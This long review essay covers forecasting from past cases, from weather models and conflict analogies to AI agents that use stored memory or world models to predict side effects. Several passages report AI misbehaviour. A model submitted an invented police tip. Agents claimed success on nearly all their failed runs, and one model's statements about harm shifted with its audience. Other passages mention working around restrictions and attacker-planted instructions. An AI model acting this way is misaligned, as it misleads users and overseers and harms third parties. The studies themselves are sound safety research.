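Sun and colleagues tested a weather model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the record contains no example. The researchers trained one version of the model on their full set of global weather data from 1979 to 2015. For another version, they removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-step scale. For further versions, they removed those storms only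 in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then used each version to forecast category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately. Its training data still included many weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from these to stronger ones. The versions trained without strong cyclones from one ocean basin did better. They showed some skill at forecasting strong cyclones in that basin, apparently because they had learned from those in other basins. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly contain information about the region, so what a model learned about storms might have applied only to the regions where they occurred.

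Removing the storms from one basin creates something like a new combination, a familiar kind of storm over an unfamiliar ocean. Removing them everywhere comes closer to creating a new mechanism, though a mild one, because the same physics applies to weak and strong cyclones. An action that worked in a wholly new way would presumably be even harder to predict.

All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall, because strong cyclones are so rare that failing on them hardly affects the average. The overall score alone gave no reason to suspect that one version couldn't forecast the most dangerous storms. Similarly, an office agent whose predictions are right for 99.9% of actions could still fail on the rare actions that do the most harm.

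A follow-up by Sun and colleagues, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), examined a natural example. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice the highest rainfall for the region in the models' training data. GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead. The paper attributed this to similar storms in other regions in the training data and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker storms. Both studies therefore suggest that a learned model can apply what it learned from events in one region to another, but can't easily forecast events stronger than any in its training data.

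Physics-based models don't depend on past storms in this way, and they seem to keep an advantage in unusual conditions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but did worse on rare tracks with sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

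The typhoon study also shows that a test can easily involve the wrong kind of novelty. Pangu-Weather's developers had presented its forecasts of two typhoons' paths as evidence that it could handle extremes, but those storms were extreme mainly in their intensity, and their paths were less unusual. Someone testing an agent could make the same mistake by having it delete files with unfamiliar names, when the effects of deleting a file are familiar.

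*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two that forecasters can use in daily operation outperformed a leading physics-based system, by a larger percentage near cyclones than worldwide. This weakens the claim that learned models generally fail on extremes. It doesn't contradict the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because these models had many strong cyclones to learn from. The weakness appears when the training data lacks similar cases, but most severe storms resemble earlier ones.

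### How conflicts end

Experts who forecast conflicts between people often rely on a historical comparison, usually the first one that comes to mind. They don't have thousands of similar tested cases or decades of measurements to draw on. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether a more disciplined procedure would improve the forecasts.

Each expert listed as many similar past conflicts as possible, rated how similar each was to the present one, and noted which of the possible outcomes it suggested. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers. Because experts do not derive the forecast themselves, it is harder for them to choose a favourite outcome first and then find a precedent for it.

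Experts predicted the decisions people had made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, the figure rose to 46%, and to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together didn't make the experts more accurate.

The gain from 32% to 46% is good evidence that using cases systematically works better than using them casually, though eight conflicts is a small sample and the method was still wrong more often than right. The 60% is harder to interpret because experts were not assigned to the group with two analogies and personal experience. Those in it may have known more about that kind of dispute. Some conflicts may also be easier to predict and easier to find parallels for.

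Even so, the number of analogies may help someone decide whether to trust a forecast. Experts know before the outcome whether they can think of a second analogy and whether the first comes from personal experience. If these are correlated with accuracy, for whatever reason, they can help identify the more accurate forecasts.

### How forecasters can tell they are on unfamiliar ground

Accuracy seems to fall in all three fields as past cases become less similar to the new one, but the evidence varies in strength. It is strongest for chemicals, where lowering the minimum similarity reduced accuracy. In Lorenz's data, even the closest weather patterns diverge, and in the cyclone experiment accuracy fell sharply when every comparable storm was missing. For conflicts, the only evidence is that experts with more and closer analogies forecast more accurately.

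An agent decides about one action at a time, so the warning signs are more useful to it than the average loss of accuracy. A toxicologist can check how similar the nearest tested chemical is, a meteorologist can check whether the analogues led to different weather, and an expert can count the analogies. An agent with a case base could make all three checks and ask for help when they suggest its forecast is unreliable. A neural network trained on past cases doesn't show which of them support its forecast, so someone has to build a warning sign separately.

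A forecast can be wrong even when the past cases are close, numerous and in full agreement. For example, once the company starts erasing archived emails, the agent's past cases of archiving still meet all three conditions, but they are out of date.

None of the three fields provides a proper test of forecasting from past cases when the underlying rules change. A molecule's toxicity and the physics of a storm don't change from year to year. The climate does, but slowly compared with a company that can change its software overnight. The success of read-across therefore supports using old cases only where the underlying rules stay the same.

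### Scoring the foresight of AI agents

To score an agent in the same way, a researcher needs both the outcome and the forecast the agent made before acting. Incident reports usually focus on the outcome. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups incidents into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic left out some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organizations' systems.

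In one of the incidents, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police tip form with an invented sighting and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. It also includes the text of the tip and Anthropic's interpretation that the model seemed only to be producing example content. It does not include a prediction by the model of what would happen once the form was sent, which is what a forecast would add.

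Without that prediction, the incident fits two explanations. The model may have failed to foresee that a detective might read the tip, in which case better cases or better retrieval could help. Or it may have been able to foresee this and submitted the form anyway. The problem would then be how it chose its actions, and a larger case base would not fix it.

Asking a model afterwards what it expected is a poor substitute for logging its forecast before each action. In an assessment of four earlier security incidents, Anthropic found that one model's answers about possible harm depended on who it thought would see them, and cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from what a model says it believed. A forecast logged beforehand would at least avoid hindsight, though the model could still record something other than what guides its behaviour.

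Incident reports also leave out the actions that went well, and foresight can't be measured from failures alone. Suppose an office agent merges 200 pairs of contacts and 6 of the merges destroy a call history. One agent gives every merge a 3% chance of harm. Another gives 12 merges a 50% chance, including the 6 harmful ones, and the remaining 188 no chance at all. A standard measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means harm and 0 means none:

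- *Same forecast for every merge:* (6 × 0.97² + 194 × 0.03²) / 200 ≈ 0.029
- *Twelve merges singled out:* (12 × 0.5²) / 200 = 0.015

Lower scores are better, so the second agent does about twice as well. It is also far more useful, because a person could check 12 merges and prevent all the damage. If both agents went ahead with every merge, their incident reports would list the same six merges.

Researchers could also adapt the cyclone experiment by removing from an agent's case base every record in which deleting one item destroyed data attached to it, then testing whether the agent still predicts the loss. In a second version, they could remove these records only for the address book and keep those from purchasing, as Sun and colleagues did with a single ocean. Comparing the two versions would show whether the agent can use cases from one application to predict side effects in another.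 The results would be harder to interpret than those of the original experiment, because the language model's training data probably included text about deleted records and lost data, and removing the cases would not remove that knowledge.

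## Experiments with agents that reuse stored experience

Researchers have begun to test language-model agents that keep a memory of their past tasks. Most of these experiments measure how many tasks an agent completes, and few measure whether it avoids side effects. The experiments still show how agents use past cases, and when a past case makes an agent perform worse than it would without one.

### From a retrieved case to an action

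*Memento* describes such an agent with a short formula. Each case c in the memory M includes a reward, which is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. In a new situation s, the probability that the agent takes action a is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here μ is the retrieval policy, which gives the probability of retrieving case c, and p is the probability that the language model chooses action a when given that case. The sum runs over every case in memory.

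Suppose the office agent is deciding whether to merge two contacts, and it remembers only two cases, the edited contact and the deleted supplier. It merges 95% of the time after reading about the edited contact and 10% of the time after reading about the supplier. If it retrieves the edited contact with probability 0.8 and the supplier otherwise, it merges with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. If the retrieval policy reverses those odds and the language model stays the same, the probability of merging falls to 0.27.

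In practice the agent reads several cases at once. It can choose the cases whose descriptions are most similar to the new task, or rank cases with a small neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to succeed after reading each one. The network learns from past successes and failures, so it can lower the rank of a case that looks relevant but doesn't help.

Neither method protects against side effects, because the reward covers only the task. If the agent merges two contacts as requested but also deletes a call history, the case enters memory with a reward of 1, and the network learns to recommend it. The formula also leads directly to an action. The agent may think about consequences while it reads the case, but the method does not require a forecast that someone could check later.

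### Where stored experience helps

The agent in *Memento* answers questions by searching the web. Its developers filled its memory with attempts at four collections of questions, then tested the agent on three other collections, which they call "out of distribution". The memory raised the agent's scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

The new questions were fairly similar to the stored ones. All seven collections consist of factual questions with short answers, and the agent uses the same search tools for all of them. Two of the stored collections and two of the new ones specialize in questions that require combining several facts. The subjects and style of the questions change, but a good search procedure stays the same, so this is a test of new combinations.

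Another result suggests a smaller benefit from case memory. Over five rounds of practice on these question collections, the agent's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.5% without case memory. With it, accuracy reached 84.9% using similarity search and 85.4% using the neural network, less than one point higher in both cases.

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, counted harmful incidents, so their study bears more closely on side effects. Their system checks for damage after the agent acts. For example, if the system finds that the agent has copied a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder, it has the agent delete the copy and ends the task. The agent then writes a rule against similar plans, such as any plan to copy files from system folders into user folders. The system checks each new plan against these rules and blocks any plan that matches.

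The researchers ran three types of agent through three rounds of risky tasks, starting with no rules.

| Agent | Tasks per round | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Acts in a simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

These reductions are large, but the agents appear to have repeated the same tasks in every round, so the results mainly show that an agent can avoid repeating an incident. The rules do generalize somewhat, since nine of them stopped 54 incidents. But the coding tasks within each category of risk are very similar, and Xiao and colleagues write that a different kind of risk usually needs another rule.

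The system also had a lot of help recognizing harm. The researchers wrote the descriptions of damage using each dataset's list of risks. When GPT-5 wrote the descriptions instead, the system still detected 85% to 96% of incidents, but GPT-5 had seen examples of the risky tasks. CHEF, the cooking planner, had the same advantage, because its programmer's rules identified every failure. The system can't detect or learn from an incident that matches none of the descriptions, so the test excludes new mechanisms.

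In some coding tasks, the harm was what the user requested, such as deleting sensitive files, rather than a side effect. The household tasks are more relevant because someone who asks an agent to put a fork in the microwave probably doesn't want a fire.

An agent could also reach zero incidents by refusing to do anything. The researchers ran 85 safe tasks and found no false alarms, but they defined a false alarm as reporting an incident that had not happened. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many harmless plans the learned rules would block.

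### Copying the nearest case

Agents tend to copy a retrieved case closely, even when it is wrong. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. They found that the more a new task resembled the task in the retrieved case, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following.

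Experience-following is useful if the stored outputs are good, so the researchers compared four rules for deciding what to store. Each agent's small starting memory was the same under all four rules.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
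| Attempts that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Agents that stored every attempt did worse than agents that stored none, despite ending up with more than ten times as many cases. The best results required an answer key, which stood in for a careful human reviewer.

Part of the reason is that errors spread. A bad output becomes an example for the next similar task, and the output of that task then enters memory too. To measure this, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same cases but replaced each stored path with the correct one. When the agent stored everything, or let a language model choose what to store, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions grew over time.

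Deleting stored cases that have repeatedly led to poor results can help an agent, but only if the results are judged reliably. When results were checked against the answer key, deletion improved all three agents, and the network agent's score rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the same agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because some good cases were deleted too.

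An office agent rarely has correct answers to check its work against, and even a perfect record of which tasks it completed would not list what else it changed. Experience-following could therefore lead it to repeat side effects that nobody noticed.

These experiments mostly test new combinations. In one, the researchers grouped the tasks by type and presented the groups one after another, so the agents faced sudden shifts in the kind of work. With selective storage and deletion, performance generally stayed close to its level without the shifts. But only the mix of tasks changed, and each action still had the same effect.

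### Tools that change without notice

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when the effect of a familiar action changes. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For instance, the field for participants is called "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. In another pair, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

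The changes cause no error messages. If an agent sends the new calendar a list of attendees, the calendar ignores the unknown field, creates an event with no participants and returns the same confirmation as for a correct request. The agent can find the mistake by reading the event back, and it can search the current documentation at any time.

The experiment tested six language models under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no experience with the program. In the second, it had just completed a similar task on the same version of the program, so its experience was valid. In the third, it had completed that task on the other version, so its experience was outdated. The final tasks were the same in all three conditions.

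| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation: the range of a number but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation: fields and values, which the tool's definition does not list | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation: fields and values, which the tool's definition also lists | 100% | 100% | 49% |
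| Complete documentation: the new meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |

With incomplete documentation, the agent has to guess whether 1 or 4 is the highest priority, so valid experience helps a lot. An agent with outdated experience does 40 points worse than one that has never used the program. With complete documentation, agents new to the program almost always succeed, while those with outdated experience fail most of the time, often even when the definition they are given lists the new field.

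The agents seem to fail because they stop checking. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before making a change. When the meaning of a number had changed, 70% of them did. Among agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, at most 6% searched first. One model noticed that the tool's definition no longer included a field but used the field anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

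When the documentation was complete, the agents with outdated experience failed in 348 runs and told the user the task was done in 347 of them. When it was incomplete, they made the same false claim in 405 of 438 failed runs. If these agents stored their own reports as outcomes, they would record nearly every failure as a success, which is the kind of bad case that spread in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

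In a comparison that used five of the changes, the agents' success rate with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. A higher count of similar past cases would therefore indicate lower reliability here, although such a count seemed to be a useful sign of reliability for experts forecasting conflicts.

An agent can't always avoid the problem by discarding its memory. Xu and colleagues also set tasks that depended on earlier information, such as inviting "my review panel". Agents succeeded in 3% to 10% of these tasks without memory, at least 91% with valid memory, and 47% to 76% with outdated memory. The drop from valid to outdated memory was largest when agents stored it as conversation histories and smallest when they used retrieved notes. Even outdated memory held the right names, though it used the wrong field.

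This is a clear test of a changed world, because the two arms with experience differ only in which version the agent had used before. But the programs were small and artificial, and none of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Results also varied widely between models. When the tool's definition was fully typed and its documentation complete, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in every run with outdated experience, while MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 5%. Qwen made the same initial mistake in most runs, but it read back every change and corrected what was wrong.

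### Checking a case before and after using it

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task to help agents whose experience was outdated. The number of calls, or requests to the language model, is a rough measure of cost.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Calls per task | Success, incomplete documentation | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
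| Notice that the program has changed | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Same instruction, next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Program returns the stored record after each change | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | not tested |

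When the instruction to read the documentation was in the system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, 98% of agents followed it in the earlier task but only 4% did in the final one. When the instruction was next to the request, all of them followed it, which eliminated almost all errors as long as the documentation contained the answer.

Reading back the result helped in both settings, but it took more than twice the roughly three calls needed with valid experience alone. The instruction to read the documentation added work even when nothing had changed and the experience was still valid, raising the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%.

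An agent can learn about a side effect before it acts by reading the documentation. If it finds out only by reading back the result, it can still repair a calendar entry, but it can't unsend an email or restore a record that the program has erased.

Reading back can also miss side effects in records the agent doesn't check. The instruction was to confirm that every requested detail was in place, so after a merge the agent would find one contact with the right name and address and have no reason to look for the missing calls. The agent can also check too early to see a side effect. If the company now erases archived mail after thirty days, an agent that archives an email and reads it back a minute later will still find it in the archive.

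Another approach is to repair a stored case before the agent reads it. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with household tasks in ALFWorld. The stored cases were all successful, but some contained commands in an older wording that did not fit the current instructions.

The smaller of their two main models completed 72.4% of the tasks without retrieved cases, but only 20.1% with the full outdated cases. The researchers then rewrote the old commands using a fixed list of replacements. This changed only 19 of 877 lines, and the success rate rose to 82.1%. When they instead shortened the cases to save space and left the old commands in place, the success rate was only 23.1%. The outdated cases hurt the larger model less, reducing its success rate from 87.3% to 69.4%, and it reached 88.1% after the rewriting.

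This result is encouraging because the cases needed so little repair. But someone had to know what had changed and supply the list. The method leaves commands that aren't on the list unchanged and doesn't try to work out what unfamiliar ones mean. It also wouldn't have helped with the calendar's priorities unless the list covered the reversal. When Li and colleagues used cases collected under the current wording, unprocessed cases did at least as well as processed ones, so repairs are useful mainly when the cases are out of date.

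### Procedures for the opposite goal

Even an up-to-date case can mislead an agent. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory with school-level science tasks, the instructions for heating a piece of tin look much like those for cooling one. In *STRATA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) call such experiences similar on the surface but opposite in direction.

In one reported failure, Hermes, an open-source agent with built-in memory, was given tasks about finding living things. It retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal and followed it step by step. It scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the tasks. This is negative transfer, in which past experience makes an agent do worse than it would have without it. The two agents also differ in ways other than memory, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

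Zhu and colleagues built a memory designed to prevent such mistakes in two ways. It tags each case with its operation and its object, and these tags count for 30% of the similarity score. It also links cases whose operations are opposites. When the agent retrieves a heating procedure, it also receives the linked cooling procedure and a warning not to confuse them.

Removing the tags lowered the average score across the benchmarks from 72.9 to 59.8, but tags alone can't solve the problem. The program scores tags as the toxicology program scored molecular features, by the share that the two cases have in common. If the new task is to cool tin, a case about heating tin shares one of three tags with it and scores 1/3. A case about cooling lead also scores 1/3, although it describes the right operation. The heating case may then rank higher because its description mentions tin, as the new task's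 does.

Links between opposites can catch this error after retrieval. Without the links, the system scored 78.7 in ScienceWorld. Links placed by hand raised the score to 89.8, and a rule that linked every matching pair raised it to 96.7. The ScienceWorld test had only 23 tasks, so the full gain equals about four tasks. A similar test in ALFWorld, where the score rose from 89.5 to 98.6, is stronger evidence because it had 134 tasks. On a set of web tasks with few opposite operations, the gain was 1.8 points, as expected if the links help by catching this error.

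The researchers supplied the rule with two pairs of opposite operations: heating and cooling, and creating and deleting. The rule doesn't discover opposites itself. An office agent could use the second pair, but a merge is neither a creation nor a simple deletion, so the rule would attach no warning to it. The designers would have to know that merging can destroy data before they could add a suitable pair.

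The same system returns nothing if no stored case scores at least 0.35, and the agent then proceeds without memory. This addresses a weakness of the reranking experiments described earlier, in which the models had to choose one of ten candidates even when all ten were wrong. But the threshold would not stop a heating procedure from reaching an agent that has to cool something, because the two tasks are similar enough to score above it. The researchers report no test of the threshold on its own, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

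### Concrete procedures and abstract lessons

One way to reduce copying is to store lessons instead of complete procedures. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of memory in coding agents. The most concrete was a full record of commands and their results. A workflow kept only the reusable commands, a summary described what happened and why, and an insight stated a general lesson without naming files. For each of six sets of programming tasks, the agent could use only memories from other sets.

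| Memory | Average share of tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Full record | 53.4% |
| Workflow | 53.8% |
| Summary | 54.6% |
| Insight | 56.0% |

The most abstract memories did best, although the differences were modest. On tasks in a command-line environment, full records reduced the success rate from 31.5% to 27.0%, while insights raised it to 36.0%. Each set had at most 100 tasks, so the drop was no more than five tasks. General insights beat more specific ones by only 1.1 points.

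Most of the benefit came from advice on how to work, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing the result. In tasks that failed without memory but succeeded with it, reused algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of memory's contribution. This helps explain the gain, because advice to inspect the code first applies to almost any program, while a particular command may not.

Kim and colleagues also looked at tasks that agents solved without memory but failed with it. They found three main causes:

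- *Misleading resemblance.* A memory looked relevant but came from a task with a different structure, and led the agent to false assumptions. In one case, an agent applied a way of writing files in the language R to a program in C++.
- *False confidence.* A memory about testing led the agent to trust a superficial check, and it overlooked a formal requirement.
- *Misapplied good practice.* The agent followed a routine that had worked elsewhere, although it conflicted with the new task.

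Abstract lessons can therefore mislead an agent too. The advice to test a change can do harm if the agent concludes that a quick test is enough. After merging contacts, an office agent might remember that it should always check a contact after editing it, check that the merged entry opens correctly, and conclude that the merge was safe.

Choosing or rewriting memories more carefully helped less than the researchers expected. On three of the task sets, agents solved 58.4% of tasks without memory and 63.0% with memories chosen by embedding similarity. They solved 59.8% when a language model picked the most helpful memories from 20 candidates, and 60.8% when it rewrote the memories to suit the task. In the earlier reranking experiments, a language model often picked out the right case, but the prompt described what a good match looked like. A coding agent has to choose its memories at the start,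 before it knows which problems it will run into.

Abstract lessons involve a trade-off when used to predict side effects. The lesson "find out what else uses a record before changing it" does not predict any particular harm, but it could prompt an agent to discover which programs use the database password. It might therefore help with a mechanism that no stored case describes. The lesson "editing text is safe" is just as abstract, but it would make the same accident more likely. The experiments with coding agents counted solved tasks, so they can't show which kind of lesson an agent would tend to write.

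### Completing a task and avoiding side effects

The seven studies cover two of the three kinds of novelty, and only one of them counts harm.

| Study | What was new | Kind of novelty | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memento* | Questions from other collections | New combination | Wrong answer |
| Xiao and colleagues | Very little, since tasks apparently repeated | At most a new combination | Harmful incident |
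| Xiong and colleagues | Further tasks of the same general kinds | New combination | Wrong output |
| Xu and colleagues | Fields, values and their meanings | Changed world | Request not carried out |
| Li and colleagues | Wording of commands | Changed world | Task not completed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Familiar operations in new tasks | New combination | Task not completed or low score |
| Kim and colleagues | Programming tasks from other sets | Mostly a new combination | Task not solved |

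None of the seven tests a new mechanism. The incident experiments come closest because they involve real categories of harm, such as fires and leaked files, but the researchers described each category to the system in advance. A harder test would leave out every description and rule about one category, such as electrical hazards, and then count how many electrical accidents the agent still avoids.

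The last column of the table matters as much as the kind of novelty, because failing a task and causing a side effect are separate events. An agent that creates a calendar event without participants fails the task but probably does little other damage. Another agent might merge two contacts as the user asked and lose the call history. A success rate would count only the first case as a failure.

Stored experience could even increase both an agent's success rate and the damage it does. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents with valid experience completed every task, and they too had almost stopped reading the documentation. This saved effort without reducing their success rate. But suppose the address book's documentation were updated to warn that a merge now deletes the call history of the discarded entry. The command would still merge entries as before, so the agent's experience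 would remain valid for the task. An inexperienced agent that looked up the command would see the warning, while the experienced agent would probably complete the merge without reading it.

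## Learned and declared models of what actions do

An agent can compute what its own action will do instead of recalling what a similar action did. A world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action. CHEF's simulator did this with rules a programmer wrote, whereas a world model learns its rules from records of past actions.

If *s* is the present state, *a* the action and s′ the state that follows, the model T̂ should satisfy

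T̂(s, a) ≈ s′

To look further ahead, the agent feeds the predicted state back into the model along with its next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) contrasts these models with ones that predict the next state from observations alone, such as models trained on plain video. Those models average over whatever people did in the data, so they are of limited use for comparing two possible actions.

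### Why a model might generalize further

Suppose a world model has learned that merging two entries discards one of them, and that discarding an entry deletes the calls attached to it. If a customer has two entries, one with twelve calls attached, the model can predict that merging them may delete those calls, even if nobody has ever merged entries with calls attached.

The model's advantage grows with the length of the plan. Twenty commands can form 8,000 sequences of three. A case base that looks up whole sequences needs a record of each one, while a correct model needs only the effects of the 20 commands. Such a model could also predict the leak of the contracts folder, because it calculates the effect of sharing the folder using the mailing list as it is after the partners are added.

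Adding objects to an environment also leaves its rules unchanged. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tested language models on block-stacking puzzles with 6 to 10 blocks, more than in their training. Models trained on the best solutions were fairly robust to the change, but those trained on uniformly random moves reached none of the goals.

Robotics offers a more favourable example. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a model that generates video of what a robot will do. The model followed sequences of movements that were absent from its final stage of training. However, the evidence consists of example videos. The model had also learned from a broad collection of robot data before that stage, so the movements may not have been very new to it.

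### How a model can learn to ignore the action

A world model learns only from the actions in its training data, so it can be almost as limited as a case base. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target. The training data came from experts, who head for the block whenever they are far from it. The agent's position therefore indicates the expert's next action, so a model can predict the next state without using the action.

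The researchers then gave the model a task in which the agent had to avoid the block. The positions and movements had all appeared in the training data, but rarely in this combination, and the model performed poorly.

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the people who produced the data choose action a in state s. A model that ignores the action learns the average over their choices:

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

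For example, suppose that when a duplicate contact has calls attached, careful staff edit it 99 times out of 100 and merge it once. Merging always deletes the calls, and editing never does. A model that ignores the action will predict a 1% chance of losing the calls, whichever action the agent proposes. That is nearly right for an edit but far too low for a merge. Yet the model's average squared error on the staff's records is only 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.01, so there is little error for training to reduce. If the staff had never merged such contacts, the error would be zero. A model can therefore learn less about an accident from the records of people who avoid it more carefully.

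Nam and colleagues built eight new tasks from four existing ones and checked statistically that each position and each action, taken separately, was within the range of the training data. They tested five world models of different designs and found failures in all the main families. Misreading the images may have caused some of the failures, but simpler models that were given the exact positions also made worse predictions on the new tasks, so the models had also learned the effects of actions badly.

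These were new combinations, which a model of rules should handle better than other kinds of novelty. Accurate predictions on familiar data also don't show that a model will predict new combinations correctly, because two models can agree on every familiar combination and disagree on the rest.

### New rooms and unfamiliar behaviour

Language models can serve as world models for tasks described in text. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict what an environment would return after each command. Most of the training data came from tens of thousands of attempts, including failed ones, by an agent based on GPT-4o.

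To test whether small errors add up, they let agents work on tasks inside the world model and then replayed the same commands in the original environment:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed commands / success rate of agents working in the original environment

A ratio near 1 means plans made inside the world model work about as well as plans made in the original. The table gives results for one of the two world models, with ratios averaged over seven agents.

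| Environment | Starting information | Next states predicted exactly | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, the simulated household | Full | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory | Full | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld, a set of text adventure games | Partial | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | Partial | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The researchers also tested ALFWorld with new layouts and with room types absent from the training data. The ratios were 0.94 and 0.96, so the model had learned more than the particular rooms it was trained on.

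This is good evidence about new combinations, but the tests used the same commands and effects as in training, so they don't cover the other two kinds of novelty.

The household model also started with a list of what was in every closed cupboard. The equivalent for the office agent would be a list of every record attached to every contact. With that list, the agent would already have most of what it needs to predict that the call history would be lost.

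Predictions were less dependable when the model had to fill in missing information. In the online shop, it had to generate the search results itself. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. In another test, which required the codes of Japanese banks, the model produced a neatly formatted list that included "Mukamal Bank" with the code 01234567. A model without information about what is attached to a contact could produce an equally convincing empty call history.

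Usefulness also depended on the range of behaviour the training data covered. In ScienceWorld, the ratio for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, was 0.49 when the data came from GPT-4o alone and 0.81 when the same amount of data came from four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini. Because GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded, this improvement amounts to about eight tasks in 200. The average ratio across four agents that had contributed no data rose less, from 0.83 to 0.91, and the average for the four that had contributed data did not improve.

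The researchers attribute this to weaker agents taking actions that don't serve the task, which a competent agent's records seldom include. This explanation fits the block-pushing result, and it matters for side effects because damage often results from actions a competent person would not take.

In WebShop, an agent can't undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate it first and buy only if the model predicted success. With up to two of these checks, the seven agents' success rates rose by 1 to 16 percentage points. Allowing more checks didn't reliably help. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 26% with up to fifty. The checks tested whether the agent was buying the right item. The office agent's merge would have passed a check of that kind because it produced the single entry the user wanted.

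### Predicting risks before an action runs

Some systems use a world model specifically to look for harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of an agent that gets a software project running by changing the computer's main version of Python. The project now works, but package managers and other services that relied on the old version break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. A safety check based only on the current screen would probably allow the change, because it looks like a harmless upgrade.

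SafePred asks a language model to examine each action before the agent executes it:

1. *Short-term effects.* The model describes what will change on the screen.
2. *Long-term effects.* It judges whether the action will help the task, block later steps or cause a change that nobody can undo. It does this in one general assessment, because errors build up when a model simulates many steps in turn.
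3. *Risk.* It compares both predictions with a list of written safety policies and gives the action a risk score.
4. *Guidance.* If the score is above a set limit, it explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action.

Chen and colleagues tested this with an agent based on GPT-4o. In OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99%. In WASP, which tests whether web agents obey instructions planted by an attacker, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The share of tasks the agent completed also rose, from 22% to 35% in OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% in WASP.

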